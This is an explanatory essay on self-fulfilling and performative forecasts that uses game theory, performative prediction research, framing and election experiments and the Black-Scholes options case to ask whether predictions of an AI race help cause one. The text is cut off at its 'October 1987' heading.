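# Self-fulfilling forecasts in AI strategy

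## How a forecast can bring about what it predicts

A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that comes true partly because people heard it and acted on it. A self-defeating forecast fails partly for the same reason. Sociologists, economists and, more recently, computer scientists have studied both. Self-fulfilling forecasts matter in AI strategy because analysts often predict that states or companies will race to build AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them), each because it expects the others to. If the people who make those decisions believe the prediction, it may help cause the race. It may also make no difference, and it is hard to tell which is the case.

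The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells the story of an invented bank, the Last National, in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Workers from the nearby factories queue to withdraw their savings, and the queue attracts more depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the rumour soon becomes true. Merton remarked that predicting a bank's collapse can alter what happens to the bank, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Afterwards, the person who spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along. Merton also mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote.

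Merton required the prophecy to be false at the outset. That condition makes sense for a bank, which is either solvent or not, but is hard to apply when no fact exists yet. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who expect violence from an unruly crowd and provoke it by attacking. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand. Biggs therefore asks what would have happened had the police believed something else, and refers to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". Most forecasts about whether two governments will race are also made before there is a fact to check them against.

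Depositors who join a run can be acting rationally. Someone who knows for certain that the Last National is sound should still join the queue if they expect the other depositors to run.

### Two states

Game theory makes that reasoning precise. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is bad if there is another outcome that every actor prefers. Suppose two states must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race for a powerful AI system or to show restraint. The table gives the payoffs for one state, and the same payoffs apply to the other.

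| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Each state gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. A state that switched alone would drop from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 2 to 0 in the second, so both outcomes are equilibria, but both states do better under restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to.

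A state's best choice depends on the probability, p, that the other will race. Restraint is worth 4(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p, so restraint is the better choice only if p is below one third. Suppose each state initially puts p at 10%. Restraint is then worth 3.6 and racing 2.9, so both hold back. Now a respected institute reports a 60% chance that each state will race, and both governments believe it. Restraint falls to 1.6 and racing to 2.4, so both race, and a forecast of 60% has made the race certain. The same would happen if only one government believed the report and the other knew this, because a state that knows its rival is about to race should race too.

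The threshold is as low as one third because the two possible mistakes lead to different losses. A state that races against one that would have held back loses 1 (it gets 3 instead of 4), while a state that holds back against one that races loses 2 (it gets 0 instead of 2). Biggs explains bank runs in the same way. A depositor who withdraws money from a sound bank loses little, one who leaves it in a failing bank loses everything, and waiting for better information only raises the risk. The threshold falls as the loss from wrongly holding back grows relative to the loss from wrongly racing. If being left behind were worth −6 instead of 0, both states would race once each saw more than a one-in-nine chance that the other was racing.

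Now change a single number and let a state that races alone get 5 instead of 3. Racing is worth 5 − 3p and restraint still 4 − 4p, so racing is ahead by 1 + p whatever p may be. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The institute can report 60%, or 5%, or nothing, and both states race regardless. Its forecast may be correct, and everyone may believe it, without its having caused anything. (That holds for a game played once. Where the same states meet again and again, restraint today can buy restraint tomorrow, and expectations matter once more.)

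An observer who sees only that two states raced and received a payoff of 2 each cannot tell which game they were playing. Much of the argument over self-fulfilling forecasts in AI depends on which game it is, and analysts disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma at all. A forecast can also change the payoffs. If an analyst persuades both governments that the winner takes everything, each may come to value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. The forecast has then moved them from a game with a good equilibrium to one without.

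### Ten labs

Having more actors creates a further difficulty. In a hypothetical group of ten AI labs, two will race whatever happens, two will never race, and the other six will race if they expect at least half of the ten to do so. A forecaster publishes a figure for the share that will race, and everyone believes it.

If the forecast is that 20% of the labs will race, the six hold back, only the two committed racers race, and the forecast is exactly right. If the forecast is 80%, the six join the two, eight labs race, and the forecast is again exactly right. Any other forecast is wrong. For example, a forecast of 40% leads to 20% of the labs racing, and a forecast of 60% leads to 80%. The forecaster therefore can't use accuracy to choose between 20% and 80%. Experience doesn't help either. An institute that began with 60% would see 80% of the labs race, revise its forecast to 80%, and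 be right every year after that. If it had begun with 40%, it would have settled on 20% in the same way.

A forecast seldom convinces everyone, and a small difference in how many believe it can decide the outcome. Suppose the six start out expecting little racing, the forecaster publishes 80%, and only three of them believe it. Five labs race. The forecast was thirty points too high, but the three doubters now see half the field racing, and next year they join in. If only two had believed it, four labs would have raced, the two believers would have seen that most labs were not racing, and racing would have fallen back to 20%. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models how expectations are revised in this way in a large population of "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Among trackers, a public forecast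 can come true even when nobody could have made a correct private one, and the forecaster's main difficulty is being believed. Hermits produce self-defeating expectations, as drivers do when they all avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam there.

### Why a correct forecast exists, and why that is not enough

Economists worried about this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that no public forecast of the economy could be correct, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Two papers from 1954 addressed his argument. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with elections, where a published poll can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

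*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out a one-dimensional version of the argument that a public forecast can be correct even when it affects the outcome. This version needs only school calculus. Let R(f) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast f, with both between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct when R(f) = f. At f = 0 the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and at f = 1 it cannot be higher. If R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, the graph must therefore meet the line on which outcome equals forecast at least once, so at least one forecast would come true if published. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for several quantities at once.

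Palacio-Vera points out that finding the correct forecast requires knowing the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast, so one may exist without anyone ever finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a fuller model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most cases of self-defeating prediction at least one correct forecast exists.

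Jumps are also common in practice. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), they arise wherever people act once a prediction crosses a threshold. In the ten-lab example, the number of racers jumps from two to eight when the forecast reaches 50%, and two forecasts are still correct only because the jump is upward. If the six labs that respond to the forecast instead raced only when they expected fewer than half to race, no forecast would be correct, because any figure below 50% would produce 80% and any figure from 50% upward would produce 20%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomising the forecast avoids this problem. A forecaster who tossed a coin between publishing 49% and 50% would be almost exactly right on average, though wrong by about thirty points every time. Perdomo gives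 an efficient method for finding such forecasts however people respond, so long as the outcome stays within a fixed range.

Being right on average doesn't make a forecast very useful, however, as Perdomo also shows with a toy case. In it, an event's true chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who stays around 50% is right on average but learns almost nothing, because the event then happens about half the time. Announcing 0% would have been wrong only once in a hundred times, because it would have made the event nearly impossible.

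Machine learning has a standard way to distinguish a forecast that holds up once people act on it from a good forecast. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) start with the example of a bank that predicts a loan applicant will probably default, charges a higher interest rate for the risk, and so makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that its use produces. They call it performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

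In a version of their main example, the stable and optimal forecasts differ. Suppose an event has a 70% chance when the forecaster says 50%, and each percentage point the forecast rises above 50% adds 0.2 points to the true chance. The stable forecast is 75%, because publishing it makes the true chance 75%. The optimal forecast is about 83%. It overstates the true chance, which rises only to about 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188). The error falls because the higher forecast pushes the event closer to certainty, and near-certain events are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of improving a score "steering", as distinct from learning. They compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, in which nothing the forecaster hears contradicts what the forecaster already believes.

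*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs problems in which the only stable prediction has the highest error of any available. Much of the field still aims for stability because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) observes, it is easier to certify and ordinary retraining is usually enough to achieve it.

For the ten labs, forecasts of 20% and 80% are both stable. If the forecaster applies one figure to every lab, the average squared error is 0.16 for both, so even the stricter standard of optimality can't decide between them. A forecaster who prefers 20% must do so because fewer labs race. That is a judgement about outcomes, and somebody has to add it to the scoring rule deliberately.

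### Performativity, reflexivity and the security dilemma

Performativity is the effect that using a theory or model has on the thing it describes. Computer scientists use the word for any causal influence of a prediction on its target, whether it makes the prediction more or less accurate. A video service that predicts a viewer will like a clip puts it at the top of the page, which makes the viewer more likely to click on it. When a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet, it sends drivers there and the road fills with cars. Sociologists of finance have been more interested in theories, especially in whether traders' use of the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options moved market prices closer to the prices it predicted. They call the effect counterperformativity when using a model makes the world less like the model. Performativity does not require anyone to believe a forecast.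 For example, a bank's prediction can raise the interest rate a loan applicant pays even if the applicant never sees the prediction.

Reflexivity is the two-way influence between what participants believe about a situation and the situation itself. The investor George Soros popularized the term. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, credits Merton and Karl Popper, among others, with having seen the phenomenon earlier. In his account, thinking has a cognitive function, understanding the world, and a manipulative function, changing it to one's advantage. The two interfere with each other when they operate at once. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone thinks, but "I love you" may change the listener's feelings, and the listener's response may then change the speaker's. Soros concludes that such situations are uncertain in a way that probabilities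 do not capture. This is a weaker claim than Merton's, since beliefs and events may keep changing each other indefinitely without the belief ever coming true. In a criticism directly relevant to strategic forecasting, *Reflexivity unpacked* argues that Soros largely ignores the part that shared narratives and mental models play in bubbles. Individual investors' errors tend to cancel out unless everyone makes the same one.

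In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced it to the absence of any authority above the contending groups. Each group gathers power to be safe from the others, the others feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on". The steps need not be aggressive. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) mentions alerts and new alliances alongside armaments. After Herz, Robert Jervis developed the idea into a spiral model of how such hostility grows. A security dilemma doesn't need a forecast, since each side may react only to what it sees the other do. But a forecast can start one, as Merton had already described. Two nations come to think war between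 them is "inevitable", each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, stockpiles grow, and the expectation eventually helps to bring on the war.

### Four questions, and a shared cause

All of these mechanisms are possible, which is no evidence that any of them operated in a given case. Someone who claims that a forecast brought about what it predicted has to answer four questions:

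1. Could beliefs change the outcome?
2. Was the forecast believed by those who could act?
3. Did they act because of it?
4. Did this make it truer?

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a forecast does not bring about what it predicts unless it changes what the players think is at stake. A forecast that only academics read does not change what decision-makers believe. If a government signed contracts before a forecast appeared, the forecast did not cause it to sign them. Acting on a forecast can also make it less accurate, as when officials believe a warning and prevent the disaster.

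The usual rival explanation is that the forecast and the outcome share a cause. Biggs calls this an "inductively derived prophecy", in which the belief reflects a reality that would have become apparent anyway. For example, a bank makes bad loans, rumours spread that it is in trouble, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The order of events is the same as at the Last National, but the loans would have made the bank fail even without the rumour. To tell the two cases apart, Biggs proposes imagining a different belief with everything else unchanged, and asking whether the outcome would also be different.

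Merton's famous example, in which a run ruins the solvent Last National Bank, is fictional. Biggs's review of statistical work on real banks finds good evidence that runs forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, as in the panic of 1893, but little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail. In the 1930s, including during the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed already differed financially from the survivors. Large depositors, who were better informed, kept their money in the solvent banks.

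Merton also cited the effect of federal deposit insurance. Bank suspensions averaged 2,276 a year in the four years around the crash of 1929, and 28 a year in the twelve years after the insurance and other banking laws came in. The theory predicts a fall, because insurance removes a depositor's reason to run. But the fall could also reflect the other laws, the economic recovery, and the earlier closure of thousands of weak banks. A cleaner comparison comes from the 1920s, when some American states insured deposits and others did not. Insurance appears to have halved the number of suspensions that regulators blamed on runs, but those were a small proportion of all suspensions.

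In a few historical cases, no shared cause could explain both the belief and the outcome. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50% return in 45 days from trading in postal coupons, but he never tried to trade them, so there was no business that could have produced both the investors' confidence and their profits. Investment still quadrupled every month, because new money paid the early investors and those payments convinced others. In July about twenty thousand people put money in. As long as the inflow lasted, the belief in high returns produced those returns.

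Strategic forecasts seldom provide such a clear case. A technical advance that makes powerful AI look close may lead an analyst to predict a race and lead a government to start one without seeing the prediction. A government already leaning towards a race may also read the prediction and start sooner or spend more. To measure the forecast's effect, a historian needs to know what officials intended before they saw it and what they changed afterwards.

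## Experiments on labels, forecasts and cooperation

Historians can seldom tell what officials would have done without seeing a forecast, but experiments can test whether words change behavior, at least among strangers in a laboratory. Researchers give different words to randomly chosen groups. If the groups then act differently by more than chance allows, the words caused the difference, because random assignment rules out a shared cause.

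### The name of the game

In *The name of the game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), 48 Stanford undergraduates played a seven-round prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Half heard it called the "Wall Street Game" and half the "Community Game", and nothing else differed. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game. The students' residential assistants had predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. Israeli fighter pilots, whose instructors made the predictions, behaved in much the same way. Even when the predictors considered both names, they expected a difference of only 15 to 20 points.

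Defecting always earns more in a single round of this game, so a name would not be expected to matter. The name mattered partly because the students played repeatedly, and perhaps also because players care about more than money. In the prisoner's dilemma form of the two-state game, cheating a cooperative partner pays 5 and cooperating with one pays 4. If guilt reduces the reward for cheating from 5 to 3, the player is in an assurance game and will cooperate if the partner seems likely enough to do the same. A friendly name could therefore work through preferences, by increasing guilt, or through beliefs, where the effect would resemble a self-fulfilling forecast because the name makes the partner's cooperation seem more likely.

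*Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a game's name changes what people want to do or what they expect others to do. In its experiments, which had 448 participants, people played only once, and cooperation was 18.5 points higher under the name "Community Game" than under "Stock Market Game". The effect vanished in two other versions of the game: one in which only one of the two players controlled her own move, and one in which the players moved in turn, so that the second already knew what the first had done. If the name made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in these versions too. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) found that labels also made no real difference in dictator games, where one person alone decides how to divide some money.

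*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) used a repeated game in which players moved in turn, and people contributed more when the game had the Wall Street name. That difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected of each other and what they thought others expected of them. The result supports the beliefs explanation, though less firmly than Ellingsen's does, because people may report whatever expectations justify their own choice. It also suggests that a label's effect depends on what a particular group of players takes it to imply.

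Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects than the first. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023) lists eleven experiments. Besides the Liberman and Ellingsen studies, two of these compared a community name with a financial one in a two-player prisoner's dilemma and reported the size of the difference. One, with 204 players, found 10.7 points more cooperation under the community name, and the other, with 52, found 8.9 points less. The average across all four, weighted by number of players, is about 15 points, less than half the original figure. None of the listed experiments that included a neutral name found a significant difference between it and the other names, so it is unclear whether "Community" raises cooperation or "Wall Street" lowers it.

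Bernold and colleagues also ran their own test on 188 people in Zurich, in groups of four, calling the game either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game. Each player had 20 points and could put any number into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Each point in the pot returned 0.4 to its giver, but if everyone gave everything, each ended with 32. The name made no difference to how much people gave when they played once. Over ten rounds with changing partners, players gave more in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game.

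### Do economics students learn to defect?

Someone who studies economics for several years is exposed to a theory far more than someone who reads a label once. If lectures teach that people look after themselves, students may come to expect defection and defect first, which would make the theory more accurate for economists than for other people. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan argued in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993) that something like this happens. In 267 prisoner's dilemma games, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. The majors were also more likely to say they would defect against a partner they knew would cooperate, so expectations can't explain the whole gap.

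However, students choose their subject, and less cooperative people may choose economics. Carter and Irons (1991) found that first-year economics students already behaved differently from their peers in a bargaining game. Frank and his co-authors tried to address this by asking students at the start and end of a term whether they would, for example, return a lost envelope of cash. Answers became less honest more often in a microeconomics class taught by a game theorist than in an astronomy class. But the questions were hypothetical, and when Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) left envelopes of cash in real classrooms, economics students returned 56% of them and other students returned 31%. Frey and Meier (2003) used records of donations to two student funds at the University of Zurich and attributed the difference between economics students and others to selection. The evidence that economics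 training itself makes people less cooperative is weak.

### Election forecasts and turnout

An election forecast can undermine itself by discouraging the favored candidate's supporters from voting. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an invented Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both. The two numbers came from the same simulated polls, in which a 55% share of the vote meant an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the 87% chance expected a landslide of 64.6%.

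The researchers then ran a game for money with 1,171 people. Players joined one of two teams, saw a randomly generated forecast, and decided whether to pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. A forecast 20 points away from even odds reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9. The projected vote share had no detectable effect. A vote was worth its cost only if it had at least a one-in-four chance of being decisive, but players in a follow-up with 238 people behaved similarly in groups of about 32 and about 512, so they were not calculating closely.

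A forecast that lowers turnout defeats itself only if it discourages the favourite's supporters more than the opponent's. In the game, forecasts discouraged likely winners and likely losers about equally, which would not change the result of an election. Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts discouraged Hillary Clinton's supporters more in 2016, when forecasters gave her a 70% to 99% chance of winning and the sites publishing these figures had left-leaning audiences. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Wisconsin by 0.8, so a small effect on one side could have mattered, but the experiment did not measure one in the actual election.

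The forecaster Nate Silver objected that the study had found people underconfident. He was right on one measure, since people who saw the 87% put the chance of winning at only 69.9%. But people who saw the vote share were further off, at 59.6%, though they had a better idea of the margin. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, reported no significant effect on people's intention to vote across four studies with 854 participants. Westwood and colleagues replied that people give up nothing by stating an intention, and that 93% of their own respondents had said they would vote. Urminsky also pointed out that the two kinds of forecast leave similar impressions when a race is close, and that when it is not, a great many people would have to stay at home to change the result. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic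 election forecasts depress voter turnout?* (2020), considered Urminsky and Shen's finding on voting too noisy to be conclusive and did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

There is better evidence from real voters about the effect of nearly certain news. Westwood and colleagues cite a study which found that voting after exit polls had come out lowered turnout in French overseas territories by 12 points. Forecasts are harder to study this way. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) argues that presidential elections are too rare to show whether forecasters are any good. If so, they are also too rare to show whether publishing a forecast makes it less accurate.

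### The Petrified Forest

Officials at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona used to warn visitors that thieves were taking 14 tons of fossil wood a year. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues suspected that such warnings made theft seem normal (*Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, 2006). Over five weeks they rotated four signs among three paths, laid out marked pieces of wood, and counted how many disappeared. The study covered 2,655 visitors.

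| Message on the sign | Pieces taken |
|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 7.92% (19 of 240) |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% (15 of 300) |
| Please leave the wood | 5.33% (16 of 300) |
| Please don't remove the wood | 1.67% (5 of 300) |

The 2006 paper shows that the first sign did worse than the other three combined (4.00%), largely because the plea not to remove wood worked so well. It does not compare the first sign with no sign at all. Writers nevertheless often cite it as proof that telling people about theft increases it, and a Macmillan textbook caption reports that visitors took more wood with the first sign than with no sign. The first two signs come closest to a gloomy forecast and a hopeful one, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). The researchers also counted pieces rather than thieves, so a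 single visitor who took many pieces could have affected the result.

The park's warning was accurate, but the park could have said just as accurately that fewer than 5% of visitors took anything. The park's managers kept their signs after seeing the results, because visitors had told rangers that hearing how much was stolen would make them less likely to steal. The park is also an imperfect analogy for a race, because a visitor who leaves the wood alone loses nothing when others steal, whereas a state that holds back while its rival races may lose a great deal.

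### Telling people there is an AI race

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that one side must win before the other. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, reports an early experiment on the American public. Some respondents read a short article urging the United States to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, or a similar warning with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for everyone's good. Musk's warning reduced support for more military spending on AI by 27%. The other two articles had little effect, and it is hard to see why Hawking's warning didn't work as Musk's did. The experiment could not measure the effect of race framing itself, because everyone, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning.

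In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) had some Chinese internet users read reminders of the competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, and more likely to think that Chinese firms needed data to compete in AI. The effect was stronger among men and graduates, which the researchers attribute to nationalism.

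Evidence on American support for regulation comes mainly from polls. In one by America's New Majority Project, a campaign group, the share wanting AI developed as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after respondents considered the threat of China leading the world. The poll had no control group, so some of the rise may come from asking the question twice, and two thirds still did not choose the fastest option. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Many Americans evidently want their country to lead in AI, but not by any means necessary.

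Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans, so opinion on the subject can change. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries chose between regulatory packages. On average they favoured safety over innovation and international over national rules, and the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI. Neither experiment tested race framing. None of these studies randomly assigned whether people read about a race and then measured their support for AI regulation or for cooperation with China.

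### From players to governments

Ellingsen's experiment is good evidence that words can change what people expect of each other, and therefore what they do, when the payoffs stay the same. Small-stakes experiments like this one cannot show how often this happens in a cabinet or on a company board, or how large the effect would be.

The small sums are probably less of an obstacle than the difference in information. *Friend or Foe?* (List 2006) studied an American television show on which pairs of contestants played a version of the prisoner's dilemma for between $200 and $22,000, and found that the stakes did not significantly influence how they played. A laboratory player knows almost nothing about an anonymous partner, so the name of the game may be the best clue. Governments have intelligence services and decades of dealings with each other, and companies can watch whom their rivals hire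 and what they build, so one more report should usually influence them less. It may influence them more where the facts are secret, as they often are with a rival's most advanced AI work.

The numbers also mean something different for two governments than for a few hundred players. A difference of 18 points among the players means that many individuals chose differently, whereas each government makes one decision. The same shift in expectations might take both governments across the threshold for racing, or change nothing because neither was near it.

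Few experiments have studied people closer to power. Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, asked 1,249 current and former American officials, think-tank staff and international relations scholars about funding an unclassified research project that had already passed peer review. Support without conditions was 68% when the foreign partners were German and 28% when they were Chinese, with the project otherwise identical. Most of the rest wanted safeguards on the Chinese project, and only 13% would have refused it outright. The experiment varied a country's name and did not involve a race, and respondents may have had good reasons for treating the two countries differently. But the gap was 40 points in this group, compared with 18 among the 7,154 scientists who answered the same question, so professional experience of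 foreign policy does not appear to make people less sensitive to the rival's name.

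## Option prices in Chicago, 1973 to 1987

The Chicago options market is the best-documented case of a model shaping what it describes. Professionals there used one theory every working day for years, with large sums at stake, and the exchange kept a record of the prices. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973, and in the same year the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. Their colleague Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, refined its derivation. Market prices at first differed widely from the formula's prices, then moved close to them, and moved away again after the stock market crash of October 1987. In *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue that the formula succeeded because traders used it and the market changed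 to fit its assumptions, not because it described a pattern that already existed.

### The formula

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price (the strike price) on or before a set date. A put option gives the right to sell. Someone who pays $8 for a one-year call with a strike price of $100 gains $12 if the share ends the year at $120, and loses the $8 if it ends at $100 or less. Before the 1970s there was no agreed way to work out whether $8 was a fair price.

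It might seem to depend on whether the share is likely to rise. Black, Scholes and Merton avoided that question by showing how to copy an option. The copy is a holding of shares, bought partly with borrowed money, which its owner keeps adjusting as the share price moves. If the copy pays exactly what the option pays in every case, the two must cost the same, because otherwise traders could buy the cheaper one, sell the dearer one and keep the difference without risk. Trading of this kind is called arbitrage. For a share that pays no dividend, the price C of a call is

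C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is the share price, K the strike price, T the number of years until the option expires, r the riskless interest rate and σ the volatility, which measures how widely the share's returns vary over a year. N(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. The first term is the value of the shares in the copy and the second is the money borrowed. If the share price and the strike price are both $100, the option has a year left, the interest rate is zero and the volatility is 20%, the copy consists of $54 of shares and $46 of borrowing, so the call is worth about $8.

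Volatility is the only input that nobody can look up. Traders can therefore use the formula in reverse to find the volatility that matches an option's market price, called the implied volatility. If the same call sold for $11, its implied volatility would be about 28%. In the model, a share has only one volatility, so all options on it that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility, and a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line.

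The derivation assumes that share prices follow a random walk in which very large jumps almost never happen. It also assumes that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow at the riskless rate to buy shares, and that selling borrowed shares carries no penalty. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes these assumptions about market conditions as "wildly unrealistic" for 1973.

### Price sheets on the trading floor

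Mathew Gladstein, a trader at an investment bank, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices in time for the exchange's first day. Call options traded that day at 30% to 40% above those prices. According to *Counterperformativity* (MacKenzie and Bamford, 2018), Gladstein phoned Scholes in a panic and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes checked the figures, phoned back and persuaded him that the market was wrong. Gladstein then ran down the hall to ask for more money so he could sell the overpriced options.

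Black started a service selling sheets of theoretical prices, which traders used on the exchange floor. One use was "spreading". Suppose two calls on the same share expire on the same day, but one has an implied volatility of 20% and the other 26%. According to the model, the second is overpriced, so the trader sells it and buys the first, which offsets much of the risk from movements in the share. These trades push the second option's price down and the first's up. When many traders do this, the graph of implied volatility against strike price becomes flatter.

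The economist Mark Rubinstein later tested the model by checking whether that line was flat. Traders had been using the model to find the deviations that an economist would count against it, and their trades removed those deviations. In *The Scottish Verdict*, a review of MacKenzie's work, Healy (2006) considers this the strongest part of the case. The traders were already trying to make money, so they did not have to become greedier or more rational for this to happen.

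The published comparisons fit this account, though only the opening day's gap is given as a simple percentage. Black and Scholes had tested their formula on the diaries of a broker in New York's small informal market and found an approximate fit, with buyers generally paying more than the formula's price. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices in Chicago were further from the model than New York's had been. MacKenzie reports that by the second half of the 1970s the discrepancies were too small to matter economically.

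Rubinstein's main data run from August 1976 to August 1978, and the "actual" price of an option in them is hard to determine. While Polaroid shares were at $37.50, one Polaroid call option traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50, a spread of nearly 8%. Rubinstein used weighted averages and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, when other pressures distorted prices.

### How the assumptions became truer

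Options had long had a bad reputation. Britain banned them in 1734 and again in 1834, Illinois banned them in 1874, and an American regulator compared them to "marijuana and thalidomide" when the Chicago exchange sought permission to open. Burton Rissman, the exchange's lawyer, believed that Black-Scholes had ended talk of gambling and enabled the exchange to thrive. But the founders had made their case to regulators with a 1969 report that did not use the model, so the model can help explain the exchange's growth but not its creation.

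The model's effect on credit is easier to trace. The model assumed that investors could buy shares entirely with borrowed money, but a Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, prohibited this. Regulators exempted the exchange's professional dealers as long as they held close to the amount of shares the model prescribed for offsetting the risk of their options, so the use of the model made its assumption about borrowing true for those dealers.

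Trading costs also fell, but Healy lists other changes that would have reduced them anyway, including faster computers and the end of fixed brokerage commissions. In this case, the model and its improving fit may largely have the same cause.

### Levels of performativity

The French sociologist Michel Callon holds that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, distinguishes several things this could mean. In *generic* performativity, people in the market use a piece of economics. In *effective* performativity, their use of it affects what happens. In *Barnesian* performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, the effect is to bring the market closer to the theory, and in *counterperformativity* it is to move the market further away.

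A trader who carries a price sheet only for show is an example of generic performativity. If the sheet changes which options the trader sells, the performativity is effective, and if those sales flatten the line of implied volatilities, it is Barnesian. Observation is enough to establish generic performativity. Establishing the other two kinds requires a comparison with what would have happened without the theory, which MacKenzie accepts will usually involve some conjecture.

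Healy worries that the standard for calling something "performed" can be too low. Economics and economies both consist of things people do, so showing that economics plays a part in the economy is easy and not very interesting. Much of what happened in Chicago was also familiar institution-building, in which well-connected people lobbied regulators for a market they wanted. Healy accepts that the price sheets meet a higher standard, but doubts that they mattered as much to the growth of options trading as the lobbying did.

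The philosopher Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects to the word itself. J. L. Austin coined "performative" for utterances such as "I promise", where saying the words constitutes the promise rather than causing it. Publishing an equation doesn't constitute a price in this way, because people have to read it, learn it and trade on it, and at each step they could do something else. MacKenzie and Bamford agree that the effects are causal, and that the evidence for them is therefore tentative. The disagreement is mostly over vocabulary, but it affects what evidence is needed. Saying "I promise" is enough to establish a promise, whereas anyone who claims that a theory changed a market has to show what the market would have done otherwise.

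### October 1987

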